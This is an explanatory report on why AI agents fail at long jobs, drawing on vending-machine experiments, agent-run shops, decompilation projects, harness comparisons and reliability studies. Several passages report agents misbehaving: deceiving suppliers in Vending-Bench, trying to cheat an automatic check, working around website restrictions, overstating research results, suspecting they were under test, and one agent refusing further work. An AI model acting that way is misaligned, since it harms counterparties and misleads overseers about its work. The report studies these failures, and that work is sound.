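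Some of the remaining problems had other causes. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to agree. They dropped the idea when someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. That failure meets the test for missing information, although a web search might have found the law. Poor judgement better explains what happened in a vote on the chief executive's name. Claudius took one employee's word that a whole department had voted the same way, and ended up announcing that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive.

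Andon Labs saw similar behaviour in other offices. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines with more than $14,000 in total sales. None made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly. During a "Happy Hour" promotion, one agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered 1,000 of these, and the agent worked out that it would be giving him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. Although it had all the figures and nothing prevented it from refusing, it then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

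### Simulated vending machines and full memories

Jokes from office staff make it hard to tell how an agent would handle ordinary trade. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) avoids this problem by simulating the whole vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders by email and sets prices, while a second agent stands in for the human who fills the machine. A run can last 2,000 messages, or about 25 million tokens. Only the latest 30,000 tokens stay in the agent's context, but it can save notes. Its score is its cash plus the cost of its unsold stock.

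Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task reached $844 in five hours. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. Sonnet's five runs all began with the same instructions and money, so the difference arose during the runs, partly from chance variation in the simulator.

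Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input length alone could not explain the collapses. Across nine models, the average day on which a model filled its memory had a correlation of only 0.167 with the average day on which it stopped selling.

That correlation depends heavily on one model. It rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111. The higher figure is also weak evidence. A model that does little each day takes longer to fill its memory and lasts more days before its messages run out, so the two measures would tend to rise together anyway.

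The paper has more convincing evidence that an agent can collapse without a full memory. Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku both stopped selling, on average, well before their memories were full, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token memory than with a smaller one. Losing old messages may still contribute to some of the later collapses.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

Backlund and Petersson published extracts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days. They show how a trivial delay ended the business:

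| Point in the run | What happened | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before message 190 | The agent assumed that its order had arrived when it had not | Friction, since checking the inventory would have shown this |
| Before message 190 | It told its helper to fill the machine, and the helper reported errors | Friction |
| Message 190 | It searched for emergency contacts instead of waiting or checking again | Poor judgement |
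| By message 245 | It thought the business would fail after 10 days without sales, when the real limit was 10 days of unpaid fees | Missing information or a misread rule |
| Message 245 | It announced that the business was closing | Poor judgement |
| Messages 311 to 359 | It treated the continuing $2 fee as theft and wrote to the FBI | Poor judgement |
| Message 391 onwards | It refused to do anything more | Poor judgement |

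The initial difficulty should have delayed the agent by a day at most. At message 411 it still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. The business failed because of how the agent responded to the delay. Through self-conditioning, each alarmed email may have made another more likely, but nobody reran the simulation without those emails to test this.

Most of the collapses began when agents tried to restock on the morning of a supplier's expected delivery date, although the goods might come later that day. After this mistake, OpenAI's o3-mini eventually typed its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but hundreds of messages later it worked out from the date on an email it had already read that the goods had arrived, and it made some sales. A single sentence about delivery times might have prevented many of these failures, but it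 would not have helped the agents deal calmly with other surprises.

### Newer agents stay in business

The collapses of early 2025 are no longer typical of the best models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder, year-long version of the simulation that adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra starts with $500 and finishes with an average of $15,515 (± $1,074). Claude Opus 5 is second with $11,182 (± $2,094).

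Newer models do not always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 but Claude Opus 5.5 made only $9,235, less than Opus 5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled the paper about the benchmark and suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were part of a test, which was partly correct because the designers did include suppliers who cheat. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly, which would reduce a real shopkeeper's earnings too.

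Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's result. GPT-6 Astra still multiplied its money by 31, so late deliveries clearly did not defeat it. Weaker strategy probably explains most of the gap, though repeated small mistakes would also lower the total.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes such mistakes visible by comparing agents with a simple program that follows fixed rules. Each started with 40,000 yuan and spent 180 days managing 20 simulated vending machines that shared one warehouse. The program set stock targets from the previous 30 days of sales, restocked every week, and finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol made 309,000, but the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000.

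The logs contain errors that a fixed rule would avoid:

- GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests for four units of a product when only three were left. It read the error messages and loaded the three, then made the same four impossible requests five days later.
- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan for a visit to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the day before.
- Kimi K3 planned 49 deliveries from the warehouse's total stock without checking individual products. The system rejected all 49.

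All three agents could have looked up what they needed, so these are good examples of friction. Shi and colleagues warn that their cases do not show how common such errors are. Besides its consistency, the program had the advantage of rules drawn from decades of research on managing stock. Some of the agents may have lost to it because they never found a policy as good.

### Real shops with human staff

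In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and hired the staff. By August the shop had made sales but no profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

One of Luna's employees arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and still had it in its records, but it had lost track of the policy and responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its rules. In a statement quoted in Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), the company wrote that Luna "needed a nudge from us".

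Customers had problems too. In June, two visitors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, and the human employee had no authority to take payment. About two weeks of emails followed, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has suggested a different explanation for the shop's weak results. In *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, he says of Luna, "She can do all of those tasks individually", and adds that something more strategic may be missing. Both explanations could be right, because the payment links would still have been broken under a better strategy, and fixing them would not have been enough to make the shop profitable.

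Mona, Luna's counterpart at a café in Stockholm, runs on Google's Gemini and also did well at much of the organising. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona turned the lease into a prioritised list of tasks, hired two baristas and brought in more than $4,000 in 14 days. The later figures in AP's *The barista is human* (2026) were less encouraging, with total sales of just over $5,700 and less than $5,000 of the café's money left.

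Some of that money went on ingredients the café could not use. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Andon Labs says Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas explained this, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona lacked information about the kitchen, and each answer exposed another gap. Its order of 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches is harder to excuse, because avoiding that mistake needed only a little common sense.

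The human staff in these shops can catch mistakes that an agent working alone would miss. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs itself employs Luna's workers and guarantees their pay. The results therefore probably understate what would go wrong if the agents were entirely on their own.

### Research projects that ran but fell short

Friction explains less of what went wrong when agents attempted AI research, much of which is programming they can test as they go. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. If small difficulties had been the main obstacle, the projects would probably have stalled before producing results. However, two projects are a very small sample, and researchers may judge work on their own questions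 strictly.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) set a more measurable goal by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Their write-ups also overstated their findings, a failure of judgement that smoother tools would not correct.

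Two newer models already knew of the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, so part of their difficulty may have been carrying it out. Removing every small obstacle might have saved the first two models time and money, but they would still have needed a better idea.

### When an obstacle is a rule

Some obstacles are there on purpose, so an agent that gets past every obstacle may not have done its job well. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

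A score based only on results can reward cheating. In the September runs of the vending simulation, Andon Labs found that all three new models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. The benchmark counts only the money in the bank at the end of the year, so money gained by cheating a supplier raises the score just as an honest sale does.

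## Which remedies reduce friction, and at what cost?

An agent's chance of finishing a job depends on the number of steps, the error rate at each step and the share of errors it repairs in time. Voting between several answers lowers the error rate, and automatic tests help an agent repair more of its errors. A better harness can do both and also reduce the number of steps. Companies can also change the agent's environment, for instance by replacing a web form with a single command. All of these remedies have drawbacks, and some suit only certain kinds of work.

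### Voting on every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to get a small, cheap model through more than a million consecutive steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *D* disks needs at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575.

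The researchers split the puzzle into single moves. Each call gave the model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and requested only the next move and the resulting position. The prompt left out the rest of the history, so old mistakes could not build up in it. For each move, the researchers collected answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other, then passed the position from that answer to the next call.

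Suppose there are only two candidate answers, each vote picks the right one with probability *p*, and the votes are independent. The winner always finishes with exactly *k* more votes than the loser. For every sequence of votes that the right answer wins, there is a mirror image that the wrong answer wins, and the first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^k times as likely. Those are therefore the odds of choosing correctly, and the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

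$$P = \left[1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right]^{-s}.$$

If each vote is right 99% of the time, the odds start at 99 to 1, and each extra vote in the required lead multiplies them by 99. Over a million steps, this makes an enormous difference:

| Lead required | Wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 million |
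| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero | 2.0 million |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 million |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 million |

Longer jobs need only a slightly larger lead. In this example, a job 99 times as long needs a lead just one vote larger to be equally reliable, which makes each step about a quarter more expensive. The total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, slightly faster than the length of the job.

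This works only because each vote covers a single move. At the same error rate, a model attempting a block of 1,000 moves would get them all right only about once in 23,000 tries, so voting on whole blocks would take far too many attempts to be practical.

In the real run, about one in 1,000 of the model's shorter answers was wrong. The researchers required a lead of three, and every move was right.

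### Where voting fails

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The next call needs only the position of the disks. Each move has one right answer under the given strategy, so a program can count matching answers. A wrong vote does no damage, because no disk moves until the voting ends. A few lines of code could also solve the puzzle, but Meyerson and colleagues wanted to study execution, so they supplied the strategy.

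Office work is harder to split into small steps. An agent filling in an expense claim needs to know what it has already entered and why, and this information may not fit into a short note. Two good emails to the same hotel will also differ in their wording, so a program can't count them as votes for the same answer.

The formula also assumes that votes are independent, but something about a particular step may mislead the model nearly every time. Suppose that on one step in the million, the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Requiring a lead of three votes then picks the right answer on that step 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of four does so only 16% of the time, so extra voting makes an error more likely.

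Meyerson and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. They reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, perhaps because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive.

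Voting cannot supply missing information either. If the records are out of date, every copy of the agent may vote for the same unworkable plan.

### Letting a test decide

Voting selects the right answer only if it is the most common one, but a reliable test can identify it even if it appears only once. With such a test, an agent that gets a step right one time in ten will eventually succeed, after ten tries on average.

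Hobbyists rebuild old video games through decompilation, which means using the finished program to reconstruct its source code, the version that programmers read and edit. In the strictest kind, the new code must produce a file identical to the original, byte for byte. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that agents can repeat this check for hours without a person grading their work.

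Rebuilding a game used to take volunteers years. On 15 October 2026 the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the site's administrator as saying that recent models follow complex directions much better. The work now goes faster partly because agents are often finishing projects on which volunteers had already spent five or six years.

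*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using agents for three months to rebuild a first-person shooter, at first without a strict test. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They rebuilt about 80% of the game, which started up, showed its menu and loaded maps.

The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic, left other parts out and replaced quick look-ups in memory with far slower ones. The reviewing agent approved many of these changes because it accepted the justifications in the other agents' comments.

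Heumann then added an automatic check that compares each function, a small unit of code, with the original. The agents initially tried to cheat the check. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that 99% of the game's functions are now present and 83% match byte for byte. Heumann estimates that the project used 600 to 700 billion tokens and cost about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them.

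The test may not account for all of the improvement. At first the agents were supposed to modernise the game as well as reproduce it, so the reviewer could not always tell an improvement to the game from a mistake. The test caught mistakes and also set a standard for correctness, which had been missing.

### Imperfect checks

A second agent is a poor substitute for a test when the work is hard to compare with the original. In an experiment described in assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, experimenters took finished refactoring work (code reorganised without changing what it does), removed one rule the old code had enforced, and asked agents to verify the result. Agents restored the missing rule in all 36 sessions where the old code had only moved to new files, but in just 8 of 74 where someone had rewritten 2,782 lines.

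In another rewrite, which kept each old rule as one matching rule in the new code, agents restored the missing rule in all 11 sessions. The tasks differed in other ways, but the results suggest that agents catch more errors when the work is laid out for easy comparison.

Even a good test accepts some wrong answers, and they make up a larger share of the accepted answers on hard steps. Suppose a test accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the agent is right half the time, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right one time in ten, about 8% are, because it submits many more wrong answers for each right one.

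A test can also show that an agent has failed without helping it succeed. *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* (Lewis, 2026) describes using an agent to decompile the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2*. The share of code that compiled to a byte-for-byte match with the original rose quickly from about 25% to 58%, then to about 75% after changes to the agent's workflow. Progress then stalled because only difficult functions remained. The agent could check for a match throughout, but the check could not give it the skill to solve those functions. Newer models may get further.

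### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They proved that a fluid at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at once and sent 2.7 million messages. They had the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

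The agents could tolerate errors because a mistake in an approach they later abandoned only wasted time, and only one group had to succeed. If a single wrong message could have ruined the proof, they would have needed an error rate below one in 4 million messages for even a 50% chance of success, and their actual rate was almost certainly far higher. OpenAI also used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful findings from each group and share them with others.

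The Lean check came after the agents had found the proof, and OpenAI describes it only as a final stage, so it may not have helped catch errors along the way. It did show that the finished proof had no errors left. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians set out to prove.

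Writing proofs that a machine could verify was extremely tedious until very recently, according to Cook (2026) in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. This friction made machine verification impractical, and few mathematicians used it. Models can now write these proofs, so more mathematicians can check their work this way.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing for the search cost several million dollars. Willison calculates that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Few office tasks are worth that much, and few can be checked as strictly as a Lean proof.

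### What the harness keeps

In 2026 the best models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to perfect. The benchmark is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, compares models in a standard harness and has more recently also tested models in harnesses adapted to them.

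In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, both models scored below 0.5%. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% with an adapted harness. The same model scored 70.3% in the standard harness, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the leaderboard and 99.95% in a harness made by Strands Agents, which sells no model of its own in this comparison.

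| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | — |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness matters so much. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

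OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Its score was still far below GPT-6 Astra's later score, so much of the year's progress must have come from better models.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted one. Extra reasoning made little difference when the model could keep what it had already worked out.

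The model scored higher in the standard harness with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than with a little reasoning (17.5%). The harness discarded private reasoning but kept notes, and the model may have put more of its thinking into those notes when reasoning was off.

The adapted harness was both better and cheaper. At the highest level of effort, the test cost $17,332 in the adapted harness and $26,098 in the standard one. Engineers have to build and maintain a harness, but if it stops a model from repeating work, the savings can soon cover that expense.

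### Why harnesses often matter less

Harnesses made a smaller difference on ShellBench, where GPT-6 Astra scored about ten points more in one harness than in another. imec, a Belgian research institute, ran three coding harnesses with default settings, and each solved between 44% and 53% of the problems. Heumann also tried several harnesses for rebuilding the game and found that the choice "barely mattered".

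The results probably differ because the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness removed something that the model needed and had learned to rely on in training. Coding harnesses are finished products designed for long jobs, so they probably all keep the essentials, and choosing between them matters less than restoring a missing one.

The tasks also differ. In a puzzle game without instructions, the agent's knowledge of the rules exists only in its reasoning and notes, so losing them is disastrous. In ShellBench, the facts are in emails and receipts that the agent can reopen. Better memory also wouldn't help with an unclear standard, such as how many files a note should name.

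This explanation is incomplete. *How good is your harness?* separated the effects of models and harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Choosing the best harness raised scores about as much as choosing the best model, and some harnesses worked better with certain models. A direct test of the explanation would be to run ShellBench in a harness that deletes the model's reasoning after each action. If scores fell sharply, the small differences between harnesses so far would mean only that none of them has that fault.

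### Practising with faults

Developers can also prepare an agent for friction by adding faults to its training. People who train robots already do this by varying their simulators or adding artificial delays. A simulated office could include expired logins, slow pages and files that change halfway through a job.

Planting problems in training runs should help most when the problems are rare. If a login expires in one run in 200, an agent that practises on 10,000 ordinary runs will meet the problem about 50 times. If its trainers plant an expired login in every tenth run, the agent will meet it about 1,000 times and can learn what to do next.

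The measured results come mainly from robots and do not isolate the effect of planted faults. In 2025, practice on real hardware roughly halved π∗0.6's failure rate at making espresso, but that practice also taught the model the task itself. The gain for an office agent could be larger or smaller.

An agent trained on planted faults and rewarded for getting past every obstacle may learn to get past security checks too. Some of the planted obstacles should therefore be ones where the right response is to stop and ask.

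### Checkpoints and retries

A checkpoint is a saved state that an agent can return to after a mistake. It does not make mistakes rarer, but it greatly reduces the amount of work that each one destroys. If an agent has to start again after any error, and completes each step correctly with probability *p*, the average number of steps it needs to finish a job of length *n* is

$$\frac{p^{-n} - 1}{1 - p}.$$

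If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and starts over after every error, a 500-step job would take about 15,100 steps on average. If it saves a checkpoint after every ten correct steps and returns there after an error, the job would take about 530. Both figures assume that the agent notices each error at once. If it saves a state that already contains an error, returning to that checkpoint brings the error back.

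In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis instructed the agent to save each function that matched the original to the project's permanent record, so the work would survive if the agent later damaged its own files. The agent was also supposed to give up on a function after ten attempts without progress and record it as difficult. That rule only partly worked, but it was sensible because endless retries waste tokens. A stronger model later matched five of seven functions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed to match.

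Retrying helps most when failures come from chance. On ShellBench, always picking the best of GPT-6 Astra's three runs would gain about 13 percentage points over a single run, at up to three times the cost. An agent that fails for the same reason each time needs new information, a different method or a better model.

### Interfaces built for agents

The remaining option is to remove small obstacles from the environment. An agent that has to make 40 clicks, each with a 99.5% chance of success, gets through them all 82% of the time. Replacing the clicks with a single command that works 99% of the time cuts the failure rate from 18% to 1% and leaves less clutter in the agent's context window.

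*CUAWright*'s gain of 44 percentage points on long web tasks in 2026 shows how large the effect can be, although that harness also let the model keep notes. Heumann's agents benefited from a similar change. They examined the original game through a version of the analysis software without a graphical interface, and they got a message in their shared chat whenever new code broke something.

A good interface can also make retries safer. If an agent sends a payment and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the payment failed or the reply got lost, so trying again might pay the supplier twice. If each payment request has a unique number that the agent reuses when it retries, the payment system can recognise the duplicate and ignore it.

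Whoever owns the software has to pay to build such an interface for each program and keep it working. A firm that handles thousands of expense claims a month may recover that cost quickly. A firm that depends on another company's old portal may have to let its agents keep clicking through the portal's pages.

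## Does friction shrink as models become more capable?

A model that makes fewer mistakes per step can finish longer jobs, so friction should shrink as models improve. Agents do fail less often than they used to on tasks that stay the same from year to year, but researchers disagree about how much of this improvement carries over to real work. Some expect friction to gradually disappear as models become more capable. Others find that reliability improves much more slowly than capability, or argue that much of the friction comes from institutions and systems that models don't control.

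### The case that capability is enough

Small gains per step multiply the length of job an agent can finish, and METR's time horizons suggest that this is happening. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January prediction that the longest 50% horizon METR had measured would rise from about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5, to about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already had a horizon of about 12 hours.

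METR published an updated chart in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 110 days. Growth used to be much slower. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

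A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* had estimated the same pace from an earlier METR update, up from a threefold yearly increase before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizeable share of their computing on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The November figures do not yet show a slowdown.

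If the hazard rate is constant during a task, an agent with a horizon ten times as long fails a tenth as often per minute of human work. If horizons grow tenfold a year, this adds one of Karpathy's nines every year. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then succeed 99% of the time on tasks that take a human about 35 minutes, and its successor a year later would do so on tasks of nearly six hours.

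Employers who need dependable work care more about the 80% horizon, which has also grown. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), OpenAI's o3 had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes at 50% reliability and 20 minutes at 80%, while GPT-5 had 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. The 80% horizon grew more slowly between those models, but METR describes the long-run trends as very similar and expects horizons at higher reliability to follow them. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for the models Kwa and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon would be about 7 to 10 hours.

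METR also assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR observed no bottleneck that would keep progress from speeding up further.

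A model that knows more also passes more tasks, so a longer horizon does not prove that friction has shrunk. But some practical difficulties have clearly become less serious. For example, the best agents no longer go out of business in Vending-Bench because of a late delivery.

### How far to trust the newest horizons

In May 2026, before it added longer tasks, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

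Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this to the task suite. It had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. Opus 4.6 also passed so much of the suite that the remaining tasks could hardly distinguish it from a stronger model. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without treating human completion times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short if METR's human testers were unusually slow or fast as a group, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not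 change the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data.

Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, and this flat range could also distort the trend. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in early 2025, with a horizon of 59 minutes, so the flat range cannot explain the faster growth since then.

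Readers often draw larger conclusions from the chart than METR does. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need little background knowledge.

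### Reliability that lags behind

An average success rate does not show whether an agent behaves the same way tomorrow, copes with a broken tool or knows when it has failed. Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear reactors treat these as separate requirements. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turned that practice into 12 measures for AI agents, grouped under four headings:

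| Heading | What the measures cover | Trend across models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions and cost about the same | Outcomes still vary, even for the newest models |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests | Most models cope well with faults and new formats, but rewording still causes failures |
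| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Better on average, but not always good at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results | Fewer violations in the newest models |

The researchers tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 others in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. It also faced five rewordings of each request, changed data formats, and tool faults that the researchers triggered with 20% probability. After each task, the agent rated its confidence.

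The researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in word choice for models that allowed it. The runs still differed, because tiny rounding differences and server load can change a word, and one changed word can change what an agent does next. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. The paper first appeared in February 2026. The later conference version adds newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and corrects a mistake in the consistency calculation, but still finds only small gains.

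In the robustness tests, most models did nearly as well with failing tools and rearranged data as without them, which is encouraging. Surprisingly, changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan" could cause more trouble than a technical fault. However, the faults introduced in the tests were fairly simple and covered only some of the changes that agents encounter in practice.

The consistency score is harder to interpret. For each task it is

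$$C = (2\hat{p} - 1)^2,$$

where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always passes scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that passes half the time scores 0. Suppose an agent improves from passing a task 10% of the time to passing it 90% of the time. Its consistency is 0.64 both before and after, yet its chance of succeeding five times in a row has risen from 0.001% to 59%.

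Rabanser and colleagues deliberately chose measures that did not simply repeat the accuracy score, so a consistency score can stay flat even when users benefit greatly. This may also help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, since failing every time counts as consistent. The researchers also suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a problem.

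The study used one harness per benchmark and a small sample of 26 customer-service tasks. But GPT-6 Astra's uneven runs on ShellBench suggest that inconsistency persists in newer models.

### Errors that change from run to run

Friction tends to cause different failures in different runs, while a missing fact often causes the same failure each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this difference for another purpose in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether very capable models will fail by consistently pursuing goals nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

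They divided errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. For squared error, the division is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-y^*)^2\bigr] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[y]-y^*\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(y),$$

where *y* is the model's answer in one run, *y\** is the correct answer and 𝔼 is the average over runs. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The share of the total that comes from variance is the model's error-incoherence.

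If the correct total on an expense claim is $100, an agent that always enters $110 has an error-incoherence of 0%. An agent that enters $90 half the time and $110 the other half has an error-incoherence of 100%, although each of its entries is also off by $10.

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, so they concluded that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence. If their result extends to office work, failures in long jobs should look more like friction than like a fixed misunderstanding.

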